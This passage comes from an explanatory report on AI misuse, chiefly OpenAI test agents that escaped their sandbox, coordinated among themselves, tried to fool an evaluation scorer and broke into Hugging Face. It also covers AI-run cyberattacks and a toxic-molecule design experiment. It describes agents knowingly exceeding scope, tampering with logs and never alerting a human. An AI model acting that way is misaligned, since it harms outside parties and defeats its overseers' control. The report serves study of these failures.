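Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, delegated even more to AI. They often gave it a general goal and didn't understand the networks it was searching. In one case, AI agents did nearly all the work of stealing login credentials belonging to more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, though people still handled the extortion.

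*Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI agent to spy on Central Asian governments* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes an operator who could instruct an agent from a phone and had let it run some potentially destructive commands without approval. The hacking group, Silent Lynx, spent weeks inside the network of Tajikistan's national railway and stole thousands of documents connected with the country's defence ministry. CloudSEK, the security company that discovered the operation, did not establish a link to Kazakhstan's government.

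Delegating these decisions has drawbacks for the attacker. Acronis' *BOSSAI*, published in November 2026, describes one operator in Taiwan who ran 12 agents against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries and told them not to bother the operator. The agents broke into universities and emergency services providers and stole medical data, but they made frequent mistakes and produced more information than one person could handle. They passed over a Honduran military base as out of scope, although the operator would probably have wanted it. However, the operator had fallen back on weaker models, and stronger ones might have made fewer errors.

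The main exception to human control is the attack that gave Otto's article its title. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) disclosed it on 16 November. According to Otto, Google's analysts believe it was the first cyberattack in which no person took part at any stage of the intrusion. It targeted French media, entertainment and education websites. People still built and started the system, and Otto doesn't say who chose French websites. But nobody approved the individual break-ins, whereas the operators of the 2025 campaign had approved theirs.

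A similar claim about Taiwan is harder to assess. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* says that Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed a "near-autonomous" attack on government systems in July 2026, in which agents took over 85 accounts in about four days. Tenable has a commercial interest in the threat because it sells security products, and it's unclear from "near-autonomous" which decisions people still made.

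### Why a few human decisions matter so much

The times in Anthropic's examples show how far a little judgment can go. At the longest times given, the two stages take ten hours of Claude's work and 30 minutes of an operator's. For 30 organisations, that makes

30 × 10 hours = 300 hours of AI work

30 × 0.5 hours = 15 hours of human decisions

or about two working days for one person. The real campaign did not run this smoothly, since most of the targets were never breached and the false findings took time to check. Still, a model that can't tell which organisations are worth attacking, or when to stop, is very useful to someone who can make those decisions in half an hour. The same is true in chemistry, where a person can choose among the molecules that a model proposes.

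Weak judgment in a model is therefore poor protection against misuse. It limits what the model can do alone, but an attacker can easily make up for it. Technical skill used to be harder to obtain than judgment. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, reports that a novice using two AI coding agents breached 14 companies. The novice also left serious gaps in the operation, so the agents' skill had not made up for the novice's carelessness.

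Human decisions can also restrain an attack. Spies usually want particular secrets and want to go unnoticed, so they have reason to leave some systems alone, just as Stuxnet's makers had reason to limit its sabotage. An attacker who stops approving each step can reach more victims but loses some of this restraint. The harm then depends more on the model's judgment about which systems to attack. The model might spare a military base, or it might damage a hospital that the attacker never meant to touch.

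None of these campaigns came close to causing a catastrophe, which would also take more judgment than stealing data. A thief has to copy data only once, but someone trying to keep a country's power or payment systems down for weeks would have to keep responding to the people repairing them. Half an hour of human attention per target would probably not be enough for that.

### Chances to detect and deter

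Claude's speed helped the hackers but also made them easier to notice. At its peak Claude was making several requests a second, and Anthropic says this sustained activity eventually led it to detect the campaign. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them. Detection limited the damage, but by that time the group had already broken into several organisations.

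Anthropic has since studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that how users organise the AI's work, rather than their technical skill, now distinguishes the most dangerous ones, and it has updated its detection to look for this. The approach works only if the company can see what its users do, so it can't help when attackers run models on their own computers or use another company's models. Silent Lynx, for example, mostly used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

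Models can also refuse. Several commercial models repeatedly asked the operator in Taiwan for proof that the work was legal, and declined to attack anyone without it. Acronis found that they still helped to build the infrastructure, but their refusals left the operator with less effective models. Even limited judgment about harm to outsiders can therefore weaken an attack. Claude's participation in the 2025 campaign shows that such judgment can fail when users lie about their purpose.

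As long as people direct these attacks, investigators can look for the people. CloudSEK uncovered the Silent Lynx operation because the group had left a server exposed. Anthropic traced two of the Changsha operators to a university course and learned that one was interviewing for a job at a security company. The threat of exposure or prosecution may deter students with careers to lose, but officers whose government protects them have less to fear. Investigators mostly learn about attackers careless enough to be found, so the known cases probably make detection look easier than it is.

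Human approval also slows an attack. A ten-minute decision may wait overnight while the operator sleeps, and defenders can use that time. ITPro quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, on criminals who used agents to run a mass attack in six hours. If a company's security staff work only office hours, an attack that short could start and finish while they are away.

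## A drug-discovery model asked for toxic molecules

The spies who used Claude in 2025 left most of the technical work to the model and made the main decisions themselves. In an experiment published in 2022, Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins used a much narrower AI system that could only propose molecules. It was drug-discovery software that normally avoided toxic molecules, and they made it look for them instead. It proposed about 40,000 in less than six hours. Nobody made any of these molecules, so nobody knows how many of the new ones would have been harmful.

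### How a conference talk became an experiment

Ekins runs Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses AI to search for medicines. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), a Swiss arms control conference invited the company to speak about how such technology could be misused. The researchers had worked on drug discovery for decades but admitted that the thought of misuse "had never previously struck us". They ran the experiment to prepare for the talk.

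The company's software had a generator that proposed molecules and predictors that estimated, from a molecule's structure, what it would do in the body. The predictions added up to a score, and the generator moved towards molecules that scored higher. Predicted toxicity normally lowered the score, but for the experiment the researchers made it raise the score.

The 40,000 molecules were those that scored above a threshold the researchers had chosen. According to *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a set of slides by Ekins that reproduces the published paper, some were known chemical weapons, which the researchers identified using public databases. Others were new, and the software predicted that many of these would be deadlier than the known weapons. That prediction surprised the researchers because the training data did not include the known weapons.

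Changing the software's goal did not make it more skilled. It had no information about what its molecules were for and no way to refuse, so the people who set the score made every judgment about harm. They also had to decide how much to publish. The Swiss laboratory behind the conference approved the paper, and the journal's editor and reviewers then cut details that the authors had left in. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the authors later briefed the White House's science office. Ekins has since questioned whether the paper should have been published, and now advises researchers to weigh the benefits and risks before starting such work.

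### What the scores measured

The software checked only whether a molecule's predicted score passed the threshold. Toxicity predictors are trained on compounds with known effects and rely on similar structures behaving similarly. Many of the proposed molecules were unlike any in the predictor's training data, so its estimates for them are less reliable.

von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, agreed that drug-discovery software is easy to misuse in this way but thought the danger was almost entirely theoretical. Structure gives only a partial view of what a molecule will do. Many drug candidates look excellent on a computer, or even in a test tube, and then fail in people or prove impractical to make. He expected virtually all of the 40,000 to be useless in practice, and worried that the publicity would bring rules that hindered honest research without making anyone safer.

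The rediscovered weapons are the best evidence against dismissing the list entirely, because the predictor gave high scores to substances that really are deadly. But a list with a few correct entries can still be mostly wrong.

A long list can be mostly wrong even when the predictor is fairly accurate, if few of the chemicals screened are toxic. *eToxPred*, a paper about another toxicity predictor, gives error rates for an older program that predicted whether a chemical would poison rodents. In a test, the program caught 76% of the toxic compounds and wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones. Three-quarters of the compounds it flagged were toxic, but these figures imply that about one in six of all the compounds in the test were toxic.

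Suppose a company uses a predictor with the same error rates to search a million molecules for some rare property. The share of its list that is correct is

share correct = (0.76 × true hits) / (0.76 × true hits + 0.05 × all others)

and it depends heavily on how rare the property is. The proportions in the first column are invented, apart from the one in six.

| Molecules that have the property | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of the list that is correct |
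|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 126,667 | 41,667 | 75% |
| 1 in 100 | 7,600 | 49,500 | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 760 | 49,950 | 1.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 76 | 49,995 | 0.15% |

The predictor is equally good in every row. When one molecule in 1,000 is a true hit, the company gets a list of about 50,700 molecules, and more than 98% of them are false hits. A laboratory that tested ten a day would need almost 14 years to test them all and would find roughly one true hit a week.

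The real proportion in the 2022 experiment could have been better or worse than any of these. A generator that moves towards promising structures should find more true hits than a random search. But it also moves towards any structure that the predictor wrongly scores highly. This is a simple form of reward hacking, and it would raise the false positive rate above the predictor's rate on ordinary compounds.

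Better predictors reduce the problem but don't remove it. *From animal models to new approach methodologies* describes an AI tool whose predictions match the results of nine standard animal tests more than 80% of the time, which is more often than repeats of those tests match each other. The tool may therefore be as good a guide as the test it replaces, but neither measures what happens in a person.

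### Design systems in 2025 and 2026

Newer systems do much better in the laboratory, at least on some tasks. ByteDance's *SeedProteo* (2025) designs proteins that attach to a chosen target in the body, a common first step towards a medicine. When the company made and tested designs for two medical targets, 70 to 80% of the designs attached. The review *Generative AI in structure-based drug discovery* describes a case in which eight of the nine small molecules that researchers made attached to their target. These hit rates are far above those in the lower rows of the table, but they measure only attachment. A molecule that attaches to its target may still be useless or harmful as a drug.

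The same review found that most of the design tools it covers had been tested only on computers, and it calls the usual scores proxies for success. Such scores are still common. *CODesign* (2026), another protein-design system, counts a design as successful if the structure a separate model predicts for it passes three numerical thresholds.

AI agents can now also run the search. *El Agente Fármaco* (Aspuru-Guzik, 2026) presents an agent that takes a goal in everyday language, chooses the scientific software, reviews the results and adjusts its next steps. One request can start calculations on a collection of molecules. In a comparison with an earlier search led by experts, the agent proposed different candidates with competitive predicted scores. It also came first on a set of 22 tasks, though the judge was another AI model. Such an agent does much of the work of producing a list of candidates,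 but a longer list from the same predictors contains the same proportion of errors.

Investors are more confident than the laboratory results alone would justify. Dogum notes in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026* that the company Isomorphic raised $5 billion this year, but doubts that AI will cure most diseases within a decade. The first small-molecule drug found with AI guidance has reached phase 2a, an early stage of testing in patients.

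### What people had to supply

People had already supplied the purpose of the 2022 list. To turn the list into real chemicals, they would still have had to choose among the candidates, make them and test them. AI systems and automated laboratories now do parts of every step except setting the purpose.

People still choose what to work on. In a project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, GPT-5 designed experiments to make a protein more cheaply. Reshma Shetty of Ginkgo told R&D World that people came up with the direction and objective after discussing several possible problems. She thinks people are still good at picking questions worth pursuing.

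AI has taken over much more of the choice among candidates. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes a project in which GPT-5.4 generated and ranked thousands of research ideas. Chemists looked only at the highest-ranked ones and picked four to test, three of which held up in the laboratory. Because they never saw the lower-ranked ideas, the chemists had less influence over the outcome than their final choice suggests.

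Robots do a growing share of the making and testing. In the Ginkgo project, they tried more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds, and GPT-5 interpreted each round and designed the next. Shetty reports in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that this cut the cost of the protein by 40% compared with the best earlier result. OpenAI's researchers didn't know at the start whether GPT-5 could design even one working experiment, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. But the mixtures were all recipes for a single protein, which is much simpler than making thousands of different molecules. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that people also had to handle the ingredients and improve the laboratory procedures.

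In the chemistry project, an automated laboratory ran 10,080 reactions. Chemists corrected some of the plans, including one that used a solvent they feared would react with other ingredients. They then repeated 14 reactions by hand at a larger scale, and 11 gave the improvement the robots had measured. OpenAI calls the system "near-autonomous" because people made important decisions throughout.

Outside laboratories can also sell making and testing as a service. Adaptyv, for example, runs an automated laboratory that accepts protein designs from both AI agents and people. Many research agents aren't connected to a laboratory like this. According to epocrates, Biomni, an agent for biomedical research, can do little physical work so far, and its makers stress that a scientist must verify its results.

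### When the laboratory disagrees

Physical tests catch errors that predictions miss, but only if somebody designs the tests well. Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* describes agents that control laboratory robots and have found proteins that attach strongly to cancer targets. In a separate search involving the muscle protein myoglobin, the system at first seemed to have found a better molecule. According to 张 (2026), in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, a Chinese news report on the work, a comparison with control samples showed that the molecule did not really recognise its target. Without the controls, the system would have built on a false result. Instead, it changed its design rules and did better in the next round.

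Mukherjee (2026), in *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake. Then it kept going*, warns that a small mistake by a drug-research agent can affect which tools it uses next, what evidence it relies on and what it decides. A predictor's wrong score for one molecule wastes one test, but if nobody catches the error, an agent may treat the score as fact and design a month of experiments around it.

Interpreting a correct measurement can also be difficult. A 2023 *Nature* paper reported that a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, had made dozens of new materials within days. The journal later corrected the paper after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims (Sisson, 2026, *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*). The laboratory works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, so it can produce doubtful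 claims faster than people can examine them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) identifies validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest question that scientific agents raise for policymakers and funders.

### Why software is easier to test

A programmer can immediately test the same program that people will use, but a molecule's predicted score describes something that doesn't exist yet. Zitnik (2026) explains in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that generating huge numbers of candidates has worked well in mathematics and programming because checking each one takes almost no time or money. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive, and often gives only part of the answer.

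False positives therefore matter much less in software. An attacker could try every program written to exploit the PHP flaws, even though most are useless, but nobody can cheaply try 40,000 molecules. Software also has standard tools and good documentation, while biological data is scattered across databases in idiosyncratic formats. Anthropic says this is part of why coding agents have progressed faster.

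Automated laboratories make some physical tasks more like software. The Ginkgo project worked well because the robots could measure how much protein hundreds of mixtures each produced at a time. That meets most of Wei's conditions for a task on which AI improves quickly. Predicting a new molecule's effect on a person doesn't meet them, because checking the prediction takes years of careful trials. AI will probably improve faster at laboratory chemistry than at predicting what a substance does to people.

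The need for a laboratory also gives people a chance to object. In OpenAI's chemistry project, chemists chose which ideas to test, reviewed the plans and kept control of the equipment. Ekins likewise recommends keeping a person involved. Human oversight protects against a system that has misjudged its task or a careless user, but does much less when the people in the laboratory share a harmful purpose. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences*, a review, concludes that specialised equipment, regulated materials and practical skill still limit misuse, and that AI is gradually weakening these barriers. The 2022 software did not weaken any of them, and its list of molecules was very far from enough to cause a catastrophe.

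## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

The chemists in OpenAI's laboratory project could stop a bad plan because they read it before the robots carried it out. Nobody was reviewing the agents' plans this way in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on security puzzles broke into Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of their puzzles had no solution, but within hours of making contact, the agents worked out how to produce the right answers anyway. They wrongly believed that a strict scorer would reject those answers, and they then spent days on an attack that could not have raised their scores.

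Most of the evidence about the agents' goals and beliefs comes from their written reasoning, the text a model produces for itself as it works. Wijk and colleagues, the investigators from METR and Redwood Research, published their analysis on 26 August, the same day OpenAI released its technical report.

### Puzzles with no solution

The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. The instructions told agents to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other route would fail.

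For many tasks this is impossible, because the flaw doesn't give an attacker enough access. The test's creators didn't intend this, but it can be hard to tell in advance whether a flaw is usable. They estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks can't be solved as set. OpenAI found that none of its models ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). One possible reason OpenAI's share is lower is that its scorer accepted a correct flag however the agent obtained it.

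OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran them without the safeguards that block dangerous requests in its products. It also let some agents work far longer than customers' agents can. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had built the research model to be persistent, and training had sometimes rewarded it for getting around restrictions.

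The unsolved tasks drew agents into the group. Of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, 93% came from the 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700:

(93% / 198) ÷ (7% / 700) ≈ 47

Agents had little reason to look for help if they could solve their puzzle. The ones that couldn't rarely gave up, and OpenAI found that they tried more forbidden approaches the longer they worked.

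### The overload of 4 July

The agents had made contact with each other before. OpenAI let them install software through Artifactory, a service that stores software packages, and many agents shared the same copy of it. On 12 May an agent that was missing a file left a note there asking whether another agent had it. Others found the note and began leaving their own, using the service as a message board. Later that month agents used Artifactory to reach the internet, and a team at OpenAI noticed.

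On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to agents in an ExploitGym test that were using Artifactory as a message board, but advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts this among several signs that OpenAI missed or didn't act on. At Knight Capital, too, staff looked for the cause of a problem while the system responsible kept running.

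A week later, late on 4 July, the agents accidentally took Artifactory down by sending it too many requests. They lost their software, their route to the internet and their means of communication, all of which depended on it. Investigators looking into the outage found that agents had taken administrator control of the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the agents' messages. Morris's worm was discovered in much the same way, after it overloaded the machines it needed. In both cases, each copy had a reason to do a little more, and nothing limited how much the copies did in total.

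The outage only delayed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about and restarted its security tests on 7 July, but the managers leading the response had not understood what the message board meant. About 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, agents had left their sandbox again through a different weakness and reached the internet.

### The strict scorer that did not exist

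On the evening of 8 July, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its puzzle was impossible because the program discarded the only data that the flaw could reach. The conclusion showed good technical judgment. A person in the same position would probably have reported it and stopped, but the agent posted a request for ideas where other agents would see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

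Within the first hour, one agent suggested how the test generated its flags. Another later confirmed the method by comparing the result with a flag it had extracted from its own program. The agents could now produce the right answer to any task, including the impossible ones.

They thought this wasn't enough. Some had read the ExploitGym paper and its public code, which describe checking both that the flag is correct and that the agent used the intended flaw to get it. The agents expected a second model to read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. But OpenAI used its own version of the scorer, which checked only the flag. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have gotten a perfect score just by submitting the answers they already had. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "failed metagame", meaning the agents tried to outwit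 the test's scoring and gained nothing.

The belief itself was reasonable. The paper supported it, and so did the agents' own instructions. The agents' bigger errors were to build so much on something they had not confirmed and to treat it as a reason to attack another company. For an agent with an impossible puzzle, the value of the attack was roughly

gain = chance that the scorer checks the method × chance that the attack reveals a way to fool it

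Suppose an agent put these chances at 90% and 5%. It would expect the attack to raise its chance of passing by 4.5 percentage points, which might seem worthwhile if it expected to fail otherwise. The first chance was actually zero, so the gain was zero however well the attack went. The formula doesn't include the harm to Hugging Face, which had little influence on what most of the agents did.

The agents could not easily test their belief, because submitting an answer ended an agent's run and nobody told the others the result. Several agents that were close to the end of their runs agreed to submit early and try to report back on what the scorer did. On 11 July one of them sent back the beginning of the command that started the scorer, but none is known to have reported a pass or a fail. Asking someone at OpenAI would have settled the question quickly, but the agents had no obvious way to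 do that and didn't look for one.

By contrast, almost every step of the attack had a quick test, such as whether a password worked or whether a command ran on another company's server. The agents were extremely good at such steps and could see their progress. They had no comparable test of whether the project as a whole made sense, and succeeding at hundreds of steps gave them no evidence about that.

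Better information about how the scorer worked would have protected Hugging Face, but it would not have made the agents more honest. Many would presumably have submitted their answers on the first night. OpenAI would then have recorded excellent results for models that had not solved the puzzles, and might have overestimated their hacking ability.

### From the message board to Hugging Face

On 9 July another agent took over PHASEONE10841's notes and began assigning work. It had the same puzzle but much more time left. The agents spent most of their effort making an answer look as if one of them had earned it. Hugging Face was a side interest at first. PHASEONE10841 had noticed a restricted dataset there from a related security test and asked whether anyone had a login.

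On 10 July an agent found logins that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. Early the next morning it found a way to read files on the company's servers, and by the afternoon another agent was running its own commands there. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that were already established on the board and found that the share taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours.

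The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol sort the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most agents had several.

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Getting logins or systems that all could use | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
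| Following an assignment or dividing up the work | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

GPT-5.6 Sol classified about 60% of the agents as mainly trying to understand the scorer and about 30% as mainly looking for solutions or records. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check this classification carefully, but the most common aim fits the rest of their evidence.

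OpenAI's scorer was unlikely to be running at Hugging Face. Some agents thought part of it might be, and the investigators couldn't work out why they thought so. The agent that had taken over the notes wrote that Hugging Face's systems were probably separate from the test, then assigned other agents to search them for a connection. Those agents found none. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and just hoped to find something useful.

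The intrusion was serious for Hugging Face but far from a catastrophe. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran commands on 41 of the company's production servers and took passwords, a limited amount of internal data and four private collections of code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* adds up the daily totals from the company's later timeline to get 17,613 actions over about four and a half days, or roughly 160 an hour.

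Hugging Face encountered a different failure of judgment when it used AI to investigate the break-in. It first sent its logs to leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a company studying an attack from someone planning one. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers.

### How the attack ended

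At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators think something outside the agents' control ended their runs, but they don't know what. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

OpenAI still didn't know that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without naming a culprit, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. Meanwhile, agents had turned back to OpenAI's own research systems. A monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity there at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, but over the next few hours the agents gained administrator control of part of those systems. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC, three minutes after agents had solved one of their assigned puzzles in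 the intended way, according to OpenAI's timeline. The company linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

### Division of labour and conflict

The agents organised themselves well for a group that nobody had set up. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, about ten a minute. Some searched for logins, some studied software for weaknesses and some did little except hand out work. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received assignments that traced back to the agent that took over PHASEONE10841's notes. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached several goals that no single agent of similar ability could have reached, even with much more time.

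To avoid spoiling each other's work, agents began posting "HOLD" to ask for a pause and "VETO" to block a plan. This sometimes worked well. In one team, a file that only one agent was allowed to replace went missing, and that agent didn't respond. A teammate looked up how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, waited for objections and then replaced the file. The first agent later returned and thanked it.

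Other attempts at coordination failed. One agent announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Another complained that a neighbour's programs were clogging a shared channel and that the neighbour had ignored requests to pause. On 13 July an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had begun adding digital signatures to their messages to prove who had written them, though one agent acted on a signed order without verifying the signature.

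The group was also overconfident. The agents' computers restarted from time to time, and the agents wanted to know why because they hoped to use the restarts. One agent announced on very little evidence that the restarts followed a regular schedule and told others to prepare, but the predicted restart never came. Trying to force a restart could destroy an agent's run. After one agent volunteered to try it and went silent, the others concluded in about ten minutes that the loss was permanent and warned against repeating the experiment.

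Some agents ended their own runs to gather information for the rest, sometimes after others had pressed them to. Many had already given up on their own score, because they thought the scorer would fail any agent whose record showed that it had seen a flag obtained by cheating. They therefore had little to lose, even if ending their runs looks like self-sacrifice. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, a blog post about the incident, objects to such dramatic language and would prefer the dry style of a crash report. Agents that still had a chance of passing could be cautious. One dropped an experiment after putting its possible benefit below 5% and the risk to its own task above 20%.

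### What the agents knew about scope

Many agents recognised that they were exceeding what they were allowed to do. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote, referring to Hugging Face's systems. Another noted, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it," and decided to continue. OpenAI describes an agent that recognised it had no permission to run code at Hugging Face and paused, until another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

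A few agents showed some restraint. One saw another agent uploading malicious files, called it malicious activity and didn't take part. One had a key that could have shut down Hugging Face's servers and chose not to use it that way, but kept exploring with stolen logins. In a third case, an agent asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. A second agent vetoed the email on the grounds that it would manipulate a real person, and the first complied. The agent that vetoed the email was apparently the same one that had found the exposed logins and the first way into Hugging Face. It had some sense of what was acceptable but applied it very unevenly, since it objected to a polite email while taking part in a break-in.

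Nobody knows how common such refusals were. Wijk and colleagues looked for awareness of scope in only 10 to 30 transcripts, and the refusals they describe are individual examples. Their evidence on reporting is stronger because they searched all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that thought about telling a person what was going on. They found between three and six, and none of them told a person. Some considered it outside their task, and others saw no way to reach anyone. Some reported problems to the message board instead, as if the other agents were in charge.

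Many of the agents recognized in their reasoning that their actions were out of scope and went ahead anyway, which rules out the simplest explanation for a harmful act, that the agent couldn't judge it. It is harder to tell whether their judgment just failed to affect what they did or they were pursuing an unwanted goal. Their attempts to deceive fit a goal of passing the test, since they were aimed overwhelmingly at the automated scorer and security software, and very rarely at people. But an agent that cared only about its own score would not have helped others so much for nothing in return, and the influence of "GO" messages suggests that some agents mainly went along with the group.

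The agents were also wrong about the scorer. Correcting that mistake would have stopped this attack, but the agents would still have been willing to break into another company whenever doing so would actually help them pass.

### OpenAI's account and the outside inquiry

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution" and had broken in to steal the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a way to produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's August summary accepts much of this, but its technical report from the same day still describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions. The report also states that the group "successfully completed its objectives". The agents did break in, but they did not achieve what they broke in to do. Wijk and colleagues found that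 by 13 July the agents had discovered no general way past the scorer they imagined.

The outside account of the motive is more convincing because it explains why agents that could already produce their flags kept going for days. The two motives overlap, since a record of someone else's successful attempt might both contain a solution and show how the scorer treated it.

The outside inquiry relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, and it had other limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, and nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July, so the inquiry left out most of the earlier misbehaviour and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigators could not question the main model, which OpenAI had locked away. They had agreed not to examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse, or how good OpenAI's safeguards were. OpenAI could also remove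 any non-public information from their report, although they say the report tells readers about any cut that was important to their conclusions. They acknowledge that their wish to keep companies open to such inquiries affected some of their decisions about the text.

The investigators learned much of the story, including most of what is now known about how the agents cooperated, only after their first visit. They first had two days and ended up with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI estimated held only about 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied a nearly complete set of transcripts. The investigators then traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact actions that had sent them.

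Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt. Wijk and colleagues describe what the prompt required, but its exact wording would help outsiders judge how clearly OpenAI had forbidden other approaches and how much reason the agents had to expect a strict scorer.

### Whether this was mainly an engineering failure

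OpenAI at first treated the incident mostly as a security problem. Its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company later came to see it as a case of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack* argues for viewing it more as a security problem, and blames basic lapses in monitoring and in the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and controls how it uses them.

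Much evidence supports this view. OpenAI restarted the tests despite several warnings, and it let thousands of agents share a service that didn't keep them apart. In its technical report, OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. According to the blog post, agents could also alter the records of their own actions, which good engineering would prevent. The two August reports differ on how far this went. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications, apparently tests, in about 7% of their transcripts, while OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the records that its scorers and monitors use.

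OpenAI later gave models ExploitGym tasks again, this time with the harness and standing instructions that its customers' agents get. The instructions tell a model to stay within bounds. In some cases, the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100. If the same reduction had applied to the July attack, about seven agents would have joined it instead of 700.

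This result is preliminary. OpenAI's report attributes the harness to ChatGPT in one place and to Codex, its coding agent, in another, and it doesn't name the models tested. The company had stopped using the main model from the attack by 25 July, so the experiment may not have included it. Seven attackers could also do some damage, since a single agent found both the exposed logins and the first way in. And the number of incidents depends on how often people use a model as well as on how it behaves:

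expected incidents = number of runs × rate per run

A rate 100 times lower produces just as many incidents if there are 100 times as many runs. The rate in ordinary use should be much lower still, because few customers set their agents impossible hacking puzzles, but products run far more often than tests do.

The experiment also supports the engineering view less than it seems to. Unlike a technical barrier, an instruction to stay within bounds works only if the model follows it, so at least part of the drop probably came from the models making different choices. That fits agents that could judge scope but gave it too little weight, because a reminder wouldn't change the behavior of a model that couldn't understand it.

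Technical barriers alone had already failed once, when OpenAI closed the routes it knew about in early July and the agents found another within two days. Knight Capital's trading software would never have looked for a way around a $2 million limit, so a simple check would have been enough to stop it. Limits on agents like these must withstand a determined search by hundreds of skilled attackers. Poor engineering best explains why the attack reached another company and why OpenAI took so long to notice it, but it doesn't explain why agents that knew they had no permission kept going.

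OpenAI could also have made an attack less likely by removing the 198 unsolved tasks, or by letting agents report a task as impossible and stop. Removing the tasks would make the test less useful, because its purpose is to find out whether the next model can solve tasks that no model has solved before. Letting agents stop would keep the hard tasks, but OpenAI would have to give agents some credit for stopping at the right time, and for many of these tasks nobody knows for certain when that is.

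## How training on checkable outcomes teaches persistence

The agents that broke into Hugging Face kept working on puzzles they had good reason to think were impossible. Reinforcement learning on checkable outcomes can teach this kind of persistence by accident. If the scorer checks only for a correct answer, an agent that reports a broken task scores no better than one that fails in any other way. An agent that takes a forbidden shortcut gets full marks if the shortcut works and nobody notices.

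### One round of training

In each round, a model makes several attempts at every task in a batch. The attempts differ because the model chooses each word or action partly at random. A scorer marks the attempts, then a program slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model, and the adjusted model makes the next round's attempts.

A widely used version of this method, which Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) describe in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, compares each attempt only with the other attempts at the same task. The result is called the attempt's advantage:

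advantage = (score − group's average score) / standard deviation of the group's scores

A positive advantage makes the behaviour in that attempt more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and the size of the advantage determines how much the likelihood changes.

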